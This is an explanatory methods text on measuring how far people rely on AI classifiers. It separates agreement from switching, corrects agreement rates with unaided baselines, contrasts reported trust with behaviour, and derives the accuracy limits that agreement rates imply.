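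The rise in agreement may mean that people got tired and checked less. To test this, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had some participants do the blocks in separate sessions at least an hour apart, but they agreed with the model about as often as those who did all 50 biographies at once. The test was not decisive, because participants complained about the number of sessions and may have been no more attentive than the others. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have come to trust the model more over time, so it is less certain for position than for the other cases that the agreement rate changed without a change in trust.

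Researchers can randomise the order of cases for each participant so that position doesn't distort comparisons between cases, and they can add position to the regression to see whether agreement rises as the study goes on. They should also be careful when comparing studies of different lengths. If agreement rose as it did with the biographies, the same participants using the same classifier would average more than three points higher over 50 cases than over the first 20.

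## Estimating how much agreement the classifier caused

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that recording whether people accept a prediction does not separate those who already agreed with it from those who relied on it. Researchers can estimate how often each happened if they have the right comparison group.

### Splitting agreement into matches and switches

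Take 100 decisions by users with a match rate of 60 per cent. On 60 of them, the user's own answer equals the classifier's prediction, and if the user sticks to it, all 60 count as agreement. On the other 40, the user's own answer differs. If the switch rate is 25 per cent, the user adopts the prediction on ten of these, so the agreement rate is 70 per cent. Writing *A* for the agreement rate, *m* for the match rate and *s* for the switch rate:

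*A* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

A one-answer study measures only *A*, and many combinations of *m* and *s* produce the same value. All of these produce an agreement rate of 70 per cent:

| Match rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 0% | 70% |

Collecting more decisions, even ten thousand, would give a very precise estimate of the 70 per cent agreement rate but would not rule out any row of the table.

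If an unaided control group answers the same cases, researchers can take the match rate from its answers and rearrange the formula to find the switch rate:

*s* = (*A* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

The switch rate is how much agreement rose when people saw the predictions, divided by how much it could have risen. This is the proportion by which showing the predictions reduced disagreement.

The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer because the classifier gave the same one, and that seeing the prediction does not change how people arrive at their own answer.

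### An example from a courtroom

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail or can go free without a deposit. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations even in cases where the judge had not seen one.

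The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when it was available. Disagreement therefore fell from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent, and this relative reduction of about 19 per cent is the estimated switch rate. More than nine-tenths of the agreement in cases where the recommendation was available would have occurred without it.

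The estimate is imprecise. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.5 points. Even if the match rate were known exactly, the switch rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 32 per cent.

The judge's switch rate is close to that of the physicians in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues. The physicians' agreement rose from 8 to 26.8 per cent when they saw the recommendation, which gives a switch rate of about 20 per cent. The judge's agreement rate was almost three times as high as theirs, mainly because the judge had only two options.

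The same thing can happen within one study. The judge agreed with 89 per cent of the recommendations for release but only 52 per cent of those for cash bail. Without seeing the recommendations, the judge matched 85 per cent of those for release and 43 per cent of those for cash bail, so most of the gap in agreement reflects the judge's own preference for release.

### Add up the cases before dividing

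Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the same formula to four datasets in which different people had answered with and without advice, including Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews. They calculated a switch rate for each case and averaged the rates separately for right and wrong advice. When people with advice agreed with it less often than people without it, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. They also entered zero when everyone in the unaided group had already agreed with the advice.

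Replacing negative numbers with zero can produce a positive switch rate even when nobody switched. Each hotel review had only about five answers with advice and five without, so chance alone would make one group agree more often than the other on most reviews. Suppose the advice influenced nobody, and everybody had a 50 per cent chance of matching it on every review. Chance increases in agreement would count in full while chance decreases would count as zero, so the average switch rate would be about 19 per cent.

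Researchers can avoid this by calculating *A* and *m* over all the cases and then dividing once. This also gives more weight to cases where people often disagreed with the classifier, which is appropriate because the switch rate is a share of disagreements.

The problem probably had little effect on Berger and colleagues' overall results. The other three datasets in which they inferred people's own answers had around 90 or more answers per case, and the remaining six recorded each person's own answer directly. Across all ten datasets, people adopted correct advice in 34 per cent of the cases where it contradicted them, and rejected wrong advice in 80 per cent.

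Dividing once does not help if the match rate is very high, because a study in which people and the classifier nearly always agree anyway contains little information about switching. With a match rate of 95 per cent and an agreement rate of 96 per cent, the switch rate is 20 per cent. It would be 33 per cent if the true match rate were one point lower, and zero if it were one point higher.

### Calculating the match rate from accuracies

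Researchers without an unaided group sometimes know how accurate people and the classifier each are on their own. They can calculate a match rate from these two figures if they assume the errors are independent, meaning that people are no more likely to be wrong on the cases the classifier gets wrong than on other cases.

In the study of university students by Spillner and colleagues, participants were right 67 per cent of the time alone and the system 73 per cent. With two options, a participant matched the system when both were right or both were wrong:

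*m* = (0.67 × 0.73) + (0.33 × 0.27) = 0.489 + 0.089 = 0.578

When the system contradicted them, participants switched 34.7 per cent of the time:

*A* = 0.578 + (0.422 × 0.347) = 0.724

The expected agreement rate is therefore about 72 per cent. About four-fifths of this agreement (0.578 out of 0.724) would have occurred without the system.

Spillner and colleagues reported an agreement rate of 73.3 per cent, which is very close to the estimate. However, their figure covers all the participants, while the switch rate comes only from those who answered twice. The result is also a weaker test of the formula than it looks, because when a study records both answers, the formula is just a way of counting them, as long as nobody whose first answer matched the classifier's changes it. The close result instead supports the calculated match rate of 58 per cent.

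Independence was a reasonable assumption here because the researchers had chosen at random which predictions would be wrong. But real classifiers are often less accurate on the cases that people find hard. In the image experiments by Tejeda and colleagues, people's confidence before seeing advice correlated with the classifier's confidence, with coefficients from 0.28 to 0.47 depending on the classifier.

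Even a moderate correlation between errors can change the estimate greatly. If the correlation between participants being right and the system being right had been 0.3, the match rate would have been about 70 per cent instead of 58. An agreement rate of 73.3 per cent would then imply a switch rate of about 10 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the errors were independent. Researchers should therefore count matches in real unaided answers whenever they can, and use accuracies only for a rough estimate.

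### If people abandon an answer they shared with the classifier

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, assume monotonicity, which means that a recommendation can only move a person towards the action it recommends. The idea comes from research on treatments that people do not always take when offered, where economists often assume that offering a treatment never stops anyone from taking it. Monotonicity lets McLaughlin and Spiess describe each person's choices by what that person would decide without a recommendation and whether they comply with one.

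Someone who strongly distrusts a classifier could violate the assumption. They might lean towards "dropout", see that the system also says "dropout", and change their answer for that reason. If people abandon a share *d* of their matching answers, the formula becomes:

*A* = *m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)*s*

A researcher who ignores *d* will underestimate the switch rate. If Spillner's participants had abandoned 5 per cent of their matching answers, agreement would have been about 70 per cent, and the simple formula would have given a switch rate of 28 per cent instead of 35. The error is larger when the match rate is high, because there are more matching answers to abandon and fewer disagreements to divide by. With a match rate of 80 per cent and the same behaviour, the estimate would be 15 per cent.

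Some studies don't let people switch away from an answer that matches the classifier's. In the income study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, a matching answer automatically became final. In other two-answer studies, researchers can count how many people switch away from a matching answer, so a small pilot study would show whether this happens often enough to matter.

### If the prediction changes how people form their own answer

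The formula assumes that users reach an answer and then decide whether to replace it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found that many people do not follow this order. Their 554 participants read profiles of criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Only some participants saw an algorithm's estimate.

Green and Chen measured the algorithm's influence with a numerical version of the same formula:

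influence = (average with the algorithm − average without it) ÷ (algorithm's estimate − average without it)

If the algorithm's estimate is 60 per cent, and people say 40 per cent on average without it and 50 per cent with it, the influence is 0.5, because the average moved halfway to the algorithm's estimate. For yes-or-no answers, the influence is the switch rate. Green and Chen found an average influence of 0.61 after leaving out 112 of the 500 defendants, for whom the algorithm's estimate was so close to the unaided average that the result would have been unreliable.

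In an exit survey, 156 participants described how they used the algorithm. About half (79) started from its estimate, 58 made their own judgement first, ten followed it completely and nine ignored it. People who start from the algorithm's estimate may never form an answer of their own to keep or replace.

The formula still produces a switch rate for such people, but it means something different. *When not to help* (2025) models a person as either adhering to the advice or ignoring it and deciding independently. Suppose people copy the prediction on a share *c* of cases without thinking about them, and decide the rest alone. Their agreement rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*, which is the same as *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*. A switch rate of 35 per cent could therefore mean either that people considered every case and gave way in 35 per cent of disagreements, or that they copied 35 per cent of the predictions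 without reading the case. Comparing them with an unaided group does not show which happened.

People may also think about every case, but less carefully because they expect the classifier to help. Suppose participants in the student study had become so careless that their own answers matched the system only 50 per cent of the time, and they switched in 45 per cent of disagreements. Agreement would be 72.5 per cent, almost the same as before. A researcher who used the unaided match rate of 58 per cent would still report a switch rate of 35 per cent and would miss the loss of effort. The opposite can also happen, if the prediction leads people to notice evidence for it and they then reach the same answer by what feels like their own judgement.

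Researchers can still rely on *A* − *m* in all these situations. If they assign people or cases at random, this difference is how much showing the predictions changed agreement, whatever people were thinking. In Dane County, the finding that recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 points depends on neither assumption, while the switch rate of 19 per cent depends on both. It therefore makes sense to report the difference first and the switch rate as one interpretation of it.

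### When agreement rates are enough

Some studies only ask whether one version of a system influences people more than another. If researchers assign participants at random and show both groups the same cases with the same predictions, the groups should have the same match rate. Subtracting one agreement rate from the other gives:

*A*₁ − *A*₂ = (1 − *m*)(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

The group with the higher agreement rate therefore has the higher switch rate, whatever the value of *m*. The experiment by Yin and colleagues on second dates offers a suitable comparison. Hearing that the model was 95 per cent accurate gave participants no extra information about any particular couple, so there was no reason for their own predictions to differ from those of the other participants.

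Without the match rate, researchers cannot tell how large the difference in switching is. If people already match the classifier on 80 per cent of cases, a ten-point difference in switch rates produces only a two-point difference in agreement, which a small study could easily miss. Finding no significant difference in agreement is therefore weak evidence that two versions influence people equally.

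Explanations often make this comparison unsuitable because they give people information about the case as well as about the classifier. For example, the explanations in the student study highlighted facts in the table of data. Someone who had overlooked the student's unpaid tuition might notice it and change their view without trusting the classifier any more than before.

Suppose an explanation improved people's own judgement, so that they would be right 75 per cent of the time instead of 67. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, their match rate would rise from 58 to 61.5 per cent. Even if they still switched in 35 per cent of disagreements, agreement would rise from 72 to 75 per cent. A researcher who assumed that the match rate had not changed would wrongly conclude that the switch rate had risen from 35 to 40 per cent.

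The solution is to show another group the explanation without the prediction and use that group's match rate as the baseline. Lai and Tan's hotel study had groups like this, which saw shaded words but no predicted label. This method works only if the explanation does not reveal the prediction. The explanations in the student study probably would have revealed it, since the system chose facts that pointed towards its prediction and coloured them green or red.

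### Inferring what each person would have answered

Researchers can use an unaided group to estimate the average switch rate, but not who switches or when. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate this from one-answer data. Their participants looked at photographs distorted by visual noise and chose what each showed from 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The model estimates what a person would probably have answered without help, and then how much switching would explain the answers they gave with help.

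The first part is an item-response model, a type of model that researchers also use to analyse exams. It predicts whether a person will classify an image correctly without help:

log-odds of a right answer = (discrimination × ability) − difficulty

The model includes an ability for each person, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each image. Discrimination measures how strongly success on the image depends on ability. An image that is pure noise has almost no discrimination, because skilled people do no better on it than anyone else. In the model, a person who answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories.

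The second part adds the switching probability, *s*. The model assumes that people keep an answer that matches the classifier's, and that they switch with probability *s* when it does not. If *p* is a person's chance of being right alone, then:

chance of agreeing with a right prediction = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

chance of agreeing with a wrong prediction = *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, where *q* = (1 − *p*) ÷ 15

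Both equations have the same form as the agreement formula, but the match rate is for one person on one image. If someone has a 60 per cent chance of being right alone and a 50 per cent chance of switching, agreement is 80 per cent when the classifier is right. When the classifier is wrong and there are 16 options, the person would have made the same mistake alone only about 2.7 per cent of the time, so agreement is about 51 per cent and nearly all of it comes from switching. With two options, the person would have matched a wrong prediction 40 per cent of the time, and agreement would be 70 per cent. Switching is much easier to detect when there are many categories.

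The assumption about wrong answers is convenient but not very realistic. People are more likely to mistake a blurred cat for a dog than for an oven, and a classifier may do the same. If both make this mistake independently, the model will count some of their agreement as switching. Tejeda and colleagues note that the model could allow for people who favour certain labels, but it would also need to allow for objects that look alike.

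In the third part, the switching probability depends on how confident the person and the classifier are and on which of three classifiers the person is working with. Participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, but in the trials with help they did so after seeing the prediction. The model therefore estimates how confident they would have been alone, using the relationship between accuracy and confidence in the trials without help. It estimates separate switching probabilities for each participant but assumes these vary around a common average, which stops the estimates from becoming extreme when a person has few relevant trials.

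Tejeda and colleagues fitted the model in two stages. They first used the unaided trials to estimate each person's most likely answer and confidence on the images they saw with help. They then treated these estimates as observations when calculating the switching probabilities. This made the calculations easier but ignored that the estimated answers could be wrong, so the switching probabilities are probably less certain than the published intervals suggest.

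### Testing the model against recorded switches

The researchers recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a one-answer experiment and 75 for a two-answer experiment. Each person worked with one of three classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. The researchers did not tell participants which one they had, but participants saw the correct answer after every image.

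In the one-answer experiment, participants classified 256 images in four blocks. In each block, they had the classifier's help for the first 48 images and no help for the last 16. Nobody saw the same image twice. Because the order was random, a typical image had answers from 45 people with help and 15 without. The model could estimate an image's difficulty from some people's answers and a person's ability from their answers to other images, then combine the two.

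In the two-answer experiment, participants classified 192 images, and the researchers compared the recorded switch rates with the rates the model had inferred from the one-answer experiment.

The two experiments showed similar patterns. People were more likely to switch when they were unsure and the classifier was confident, and they switched more often with more accurate classifiers. Tejeda and colleagues describe the match as qualitative and acknowledge that the rates differed somewhat. When they tested the model on answers they had not used to fit it, it predicted the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the classifier's help improved people's accuracy.

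This is good evidence that the model can detect what makes people switch more or less often. It is weaker evidence that a particular inferred rate is correct, because the recorded rates came from different people using a different procedure. If the inferred and recorded rates differ, the model may be wrong, or answering first may have changed people's behaviour. Even if the rates match closely, the model's error and the effect of answering first could have cancelled out.

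A stricter test would use only the two-answer design, with some blocks where people work without help. For the other blocks, researchers could give the model only the final answers, have it infer how often people switched, and compare that with how often the same people actually did. This would test the model's calculations, but it would not show how people behave when they see the prediction immediately.

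### Later work with the same task

The same team has continued to use the image task without fitting the switching model. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people did the one-answer version, again alternating between blocks with and without help. The model would have suited these data, but the researchers instead compared people's accuracy with what they could have achieved by perfectly combining their answers with the classifier's.

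*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) used the two-answer design and recorded switches directly. Some of the 135 participants saw how confident the classifier was in each category, and the rest saw only its top choice. Showing the confidence raised the odds of switching by 56 per cent with the least accurate classifier and 41 per cent with the middle one, but lowered them by 30 per cent with the most accurate. The original one-answer experiment always showed participants the classifier's confidence, so its inferred switch rates may not apply to a system that shows only a label.

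*Offloading Score* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure reliance in AI-assisted programming, where people seldom produce a single answer that researchers can match against a prediction. For a step that a programmer completed with AI, the method substitutes an estimate of the steps they would have taken alone. Researchers can use an unaided group to measure how often people choose the classifier's answer on their own, but they can't check the estimated programming steps this way unless they also watch people do the same work without AI.

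## Checking whether agreement reflects trust

Showing the judge in Dane County a recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to agree with it. The judge may have trusted the scoring formula, or may have found a decision easier to defend when it matched an official recommendation. Researchers who know that a classifier changed people's answers still need to find out whether trust was the reason.

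### Two views of following advice

Researchers who measure trust by counting agreement or switching treat following advice as trust shown in behaviour. This has some basis, since people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they distrust. Questionnaires, by contrast, depend on people describing their own attitude accurately. Papenmeier and colleagues measured behaviour as well as reported trust partly for this reason. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people complied with a request almost as readily when given a meaningless reason as when given an informative one. Someone who follows a classifier without thinking may trust it in a way they would not report afterwards.

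Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and reliance are different, and that trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Researchers who use only a questionnaire may wrongly assume that people who report trust will use the system, while those who record only behaviour may wrongly assume that people who use the system trust it.

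Some philosophers say that people cannot trust software at all, because trusting someone means accepting that they could betray you, and a classifier cannot betray anyone. Lee and See's definition of trust avoids this problem because it requires only that the system might fail to help.

The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it also has testable consequences. If following advice is simply trust expressed in behaviour, people who follow a classifier more should report trusting it more, and whatever changes how much they follow it should change their reported trust in the same direction. If trust is only one cause of following advice, other causes should be able to change how much people follow it while their trust stays the same or falls.

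### Other reasons for following a classifier

Low self-confidence is one such cause. In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), people reported relying more on a model when they were unsure of themselves, even though they trusted its predictions less. The study had 112 people predict whether individuals earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction and answered again, then rated from one to seven how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction for that person. The researchers had chosen the profiles so that participants would feel confident about half of them. On those profiles, reliance ratings were 7.8 per cent lower than on the others, and trust ratings were 5 per cent higher.

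People also follow classifiers to save effort, which may be why agreement rose during the study of short biographies by Zhang, Tong and colleagues. Time pressure can also lead people to follow a classifier when they would prefer to check it. A content moderator with ten seconds for each post may accept the classifier's labels for lack of time to read the posts properly.

Low stakes make it easier for people to follow a classifier they doubt. A worker who loses two cents for misjudging a hotel review has little reason to reject the classifier's label. When more is at stake, people might check even a system they trust, as when a doctor orders another test before acting on its advice.

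Finally, people may follow a classifier because they have no better alternative. Someone with no medical training who has to say whether a scan shows a tumour will probably follow the classifier, because their own guess would be worse. Papantonis and Belle cite earlier research in which operators handed a task to automation only when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A person with little trust in a classifier and even less in their own judgement can therefore have a very high agreement rate.

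Two recent studies found that people's knowledge affected trust and reliance differently. In Spillner and colleagues' study of university students, those who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the system but relied on it as much as the others. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts recommended, then had them talk to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI reported less trust in the assistant's competence but relied on it more when they decided again. This result is less relevant to agreement rates than the student study's, because an assistant that argues its case may influence people differently from a classifier that shows a label.

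### Comparing reported trust with behaviour

Papenmeier and colleagues found a mismatch between what people reported and what they did. They built three classifiers for offensive tweets, which were right 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time. Some of the 286 participants saw only the classifier's labels, while others also saw highlighted words, either those that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random. The researchers measured "observed trust" as the share of opportunities in which people changed their answer to match a wrong label.

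| Classifier | Reported trust (five-point scale) | Changes to match a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate, no highlighting | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% accurate, influential words highlighted | 2.7 | 36% |
| 3% accurate, no highlighting | 2.0 | 9% |

Of the nine combinations of classifier and highlighting, the one with the highest reported trust had the lowest observed trust. Observed trust was slightly higher for a classifier that was almost always wrong than for one that was almost always right, which suggests that it is not a good measure of trust.

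However, these percentages come from very few decisions. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the numbers for the group with the highest observed trust. Each person saw 15 tweets, so the most accurate classifier made at most one mistake per person. Of the 30 people in the group, 16 saw no mistakes. Four of the other 14 changed their answer to match the wrong label, which is 29 per cent. The paper gives 36 per cent, perhaps because it uses a different count of opportunities. With only 14 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the thesis figure runs from about 12 to 55 per cent. The mismatch may mean that people's behaviour did not reflect their trust, or only that one decision per person is too little to measure it. Papenmeier and colleagues call their measure of observed trust ambiguous and say it needs validation.

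Papantonis and Belle compared trials in which people switched to the model's answer with trials in which they did not. When people switched, their ratings of reliance were 33 per cent higher, but their ratings of trust were only 5.5 per cent higher. The increase in reliance is unsurprising, since people who switch are relying on the model's answer. The small increase in trust is more informative, but it may understate the connection between trust and switching. The trials without a switch included many in which people had agreed with the model from the start, and people probably trust predictions they already agree with. A better test would compare switches only with trials in which people saw a contradictory prediction and rejected it. Papantonis and Belle also had too few disagreements for reliable significance tests, so they present the pattern as qualitative.

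In 29 per cent of the trials where people's answers matched the model's, people rated their reliance on it below three out of seven. These trials count in full towards the agreement rate, even though people said they had hardly used the model.

Spillner and colleagues made a simpler comparison in a larger sample of 298 participants. Reported trust correlated with the agreement rate at .25 (95 per cent confidence interval .14 to .35), so differences in reported trust account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement rates between people. Researchers usually expect two measures of the same thing to correlate above .5 or .7, so Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct.

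The correlation is weak partly because 15 decisions give only a rough estimate of how inclined someone is to agree. If everyone had had the same 73 per cent chance of agreeing on every case, luck alone would have given individual agreement rates a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, close to the actual figure of 12.5. Luck explains somewhat less of the variation if some cases attract more agreement than others, but even a perfect measure of trust would probably have had a fairly modest correlation with these rates.

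Luck is a less convincing explanation for the switch rate. The rate's standard deviation was 26 points, compared with roughly 20 if everyone had been equally likely to switch, yet its correlation with reported trust was also .25. Trust and reliance may be more closely related than the raw figures suggest, but in a study like this one, a researcher can infer very little about a person's trust in the system from their agreement rate alone.

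### Why averages give higher correlations

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports correlations of .80 to .95 between trust and switching, which seem to contradict those of Spillner and colleagues. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each participant answered 30 problems, before and after seeing a simulated AI's prediction and its confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated from zero to ten how much they trusted the AI to help them.

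The researchers divided the participants into three groups by task and by whether the AI's stated confidence was accurate or too high. For each group, they pooled the problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. They sorted these by the trust the participant had reported after the previous problem, calculated a switch rate for each level of trust, and correlated the levels with the rates. Each correlation is therefore based on at most 11 averages.

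Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 20 per cent for people who report no trust to 80 per cent for those who report the maximum, and every level of trust is equally common. The correlation between trust and the average switch rate at each level would be 1. The correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about .38, because many people with high trust don't switch and many with low trust do. Averaging removes this variation, including any that comes from self-confidence, effort or haste.

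The correlations of .80 to .95 measure how closely average behaviour follows reported trust. They are not comparable with the correlation of .25, which measures how well one person's behaviour reflects that person's trust, and all of them could be correct for the same group of people. Anyone using an agreement or switch rate as a measure of trust needs the correlation across individuals.

Other features of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment may have strengthened the relationship. Participants learned the correct answer each time, so their trust and behaviour could respond to the AI's latest successes and failures. They also stated their trust just before the next problem, which may have encouraged them to act consistently with it. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study reported their trust only once, at the end.

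The experiment is still good evidence that trust and reliance are related. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. This fits with Scharowski and colleagues, who accept that trust is a cause of reliance and deny only that the two are the same. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from the record of a session, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of .51 with the trust people reported in new sessions, and none of the methods was good at identifying moments of very high or low trust.

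### How agreement can produce trust

Trust and agreement may also correlate because agreement makes people trust a classifier. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with predictions about speed dates. They used a pilot study to find dates that people judged confidently and mostly in the same way, though not always correctly. In the main experiment, 301 people each judged 20 of these dates, giving their own answer before seeing a model's prediction. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority's answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the dates.

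The researchers balanced the model's mistakes so that it was right on exactly 70 per cent of the dates in every group. Participants did not learn whether any answer was correct. They then judged ten harder dates, on which the model's predictions were the same for everyone.

People who had more often seen the model agree with them trusted it more and believed it was more accurate, although its accuracy was the same in all groups. They were also more likely to follow it on the harder dates, including when it was wrong. Without feedback, they seem to have assumed that their own confident answers were right and judged the model by how often it matched them.

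If agreement leads people to trust a system, that could explain part of the correlation that Spillner and colleagues found. Their participants did not learn any correct answers while they were making decisions. Someone whose views usually matched the system's would have had a high agreement rate from the start and could have come to trust the system because of it. Trust and agreement would then be correlated even if trust had not changed any answers. The effect may be weaker in a one-answer design, where people do not commit to a view before seeing the prediction. Lu and Yin's participants did commit to one, and then saw on screen whether the model agreed.

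In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of those dates. After that, the model's accuracy affected how often people followed it, but earlier agreement had no clear overall effect. Among people who learned that the model had been right 80 per cent of the time, those it had agreed with more often still considered it more competent and reliable, but they followed it slightly less, though not significantly so. Lu and Yin suggest that when an accurate model has often contradicted people, they start to doubt themselves and rely on it more. If so, self-doubt increased these people's reliance on the model even though they thought less highly of it than those it had agreed with more often.

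### Asking about trust and reporting agreement

Researchers who want to measure trust should use an established questionnaire about the system as a whole, such as the 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues that Scharowski and colleagues recommend. If there is room for only one question, they can ask how much people trust the system to help them with the task, as Srinivasan and Thomason did, which is close to Lee and See's definition of trust. Papantonis and Belle's question about trust in a single prediction is less suitable, because people may answer yes because they had already reached the same conclusion. Asking how confident people are in their own ability is also useful, since self-doubt can raise agreement without raising trust.

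To study whether trust leads to agreement, researchers should ask participants how much they trust the classifier after a few practice cases and before the cases used to calculate the agreement rate. Trust reported only at the end may be a result of having agreed with the classifier. Researchers who also want to know how trust changed can ask again at the end, before telling participants how accurate they or the classifier were. Asking after every case shows changes in more detail, but it takes time and may influence the next answer. To check whether asking about trust affects agreement, researchers can leave out the early question for a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' agreement rates.

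Researchers who measured only agreement should report it as agreement. For Lai and Tan's hotel study, they could write that people agreed with the classifier more often with influential words highlighted than with random words highlighted. If the researchers assigned people at random, they can also say that highlighting the influential words increased agreement. They can mention greater trust as a possible reason, but should not say that the highlighting increased trust.

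Papantonis and Belle suggest that researchers who don't measure trust could state their hypotheses in terms of reliance instead. "Reliance" works well when a study measures whether people switch to the classifier's answer. When people answer only once, even "reliance" may be too strong, because some of them would have given the same answer without the classifier. "Agreement" is safer, and researchers should use it in the title and abstract as well as the results.

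## What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

A classifier's accuracy and the rate at which users agree with it limit how accurate those users can be. But even if the classifier is usually right, users who agree with it more often don't necessarily make better decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits for the one-answer design and decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan.

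### Four possible outcomes

A prediction is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or overrides it. Following means only that the user's answer is the same as the prediction, and overriding that it is different, whatever the user was thinking. This gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Prediction | User's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right following | Right | Same | Right |
| Wrong following | Wrong | Same | Wrong |
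| Right overriding | Wrong | Different | Right |
| Wrong overriding | Right | Different | Wrong |

With two options, anyone who overrides a wrong prediction gets the case right, because there is only one other answer to give. As shares of all decisions:

agreement rate = right following + wrong following

aided accuracy = right following + right overriding

classifier's accuracy = right following + wrong overriding

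Users raise both their agreement with the classifier and their accuracy when using it only when they follow a correct prediction. Following a wrong prediction raises agreement but not accuracy, while replacing a wrong prediction with the right answer raises accuracy and lowers agreement.

In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, participants rightly followed the advice in 54.2 per cent of decisions, wrongly followed it in 15.3 per cent, rightly overrode it in 9.7 per cent and wrongly overrode it in 20.8 per cent. They therefore agreed with the advice in 69.5 per cent of decisions and were right in 63.9 per cent. Following all of the advice would have raised their accuracy by 11 points, because they overrode right advice in about twice as many decisions as wrong advice.

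### Ten cases, seven followed

In Schoeffer and colleagues' main example, a classifier is right on seven of ten cases and a user follows it on seven. The agreement rate and the classifier's accuracy are both 70 per cent. The user overrides three predictions, and their accuracy depends on which three:

| Right following | Wrong following | Right overriding | Wrong overriding | Aided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
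| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 40% |

Accuracy changes in steps of 20 percentage points because each step affects two cases. A user who overrides a wrong prediction instead of a right one corrects one mistake and avoids making another.

### The range for any agreement rate

The same reasoning works for any agreement rate *A* and classifier accuracy *c*. Let *x* be the share of decisions that are right following. Wrong following is then *A* − *x*. The classifier is wrong on 1 − *c* of the cases, so right overriding is (1 − *c*) − (*A* − *x*). Adding right following and right overriding gives:

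aided accuracy = 2*x* + 1 − *A* − *c*

Once *A* and *c* are fixed, only *x* can change. It is highest when users follow as many right predictions as possible, which makes *x* equal to *A* or *c*, whichever is smaller. It is lowest when they follow every wrong prediction before any right one. In that case *x* is *A* − (1 − *c*), or zero if there are enough wrong predictions to account for all the agreement. Putting these values into the formula gives the range:

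lowest accuracy = |*A* + *c* − 1|

highest accuracy = 1 − |*A* − *c*|

The bars mean that a negative result loses its minus sign. When *A* and *c* are both 70 per cent, the range is 40 to 100 per cent, as in the table.

Users can be right every time only if their agreement rate, *A*, equals the classifier's accuracy, *c*. Users who agree more often than that must be following some wrong predictions, and those who agree less often must be overriding some right ones. Users can be more accurate than the classifier only if *A* is greater than 2*c* − 1, which is 40 per cent for a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent for one with 90 per cent accuracy.

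Very different agreement rates can produce the same accuracy. Suppose users of a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy agree with it half the time and get half their answers right. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise the users' accuracy to 60 per cent. The first lowers agreement to 30 per cent, and all the predictions people still follow are right. The second raises agreement to 90 per cent, but every remaining override is a mistake because the classifier was right in those cases. A researcher who counted only agreement would conclude that the second explanation had helped and the first had done harm.

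Participants' agreement with the classifier differed by 26 percentage points between two real experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues analysed, but their accuracy differed by only two. In the first experiment, by Liu and colleagues, participants agreed with the classifier 85.9 per cent of the time and were right 61.5 per cent of the time, about six points below the classifier's own accuracy. In the second, they agreed 59.6 per cent of the time and were right 59.5 per cent of the time, slightly better than their classifier's 57.1 per cent.

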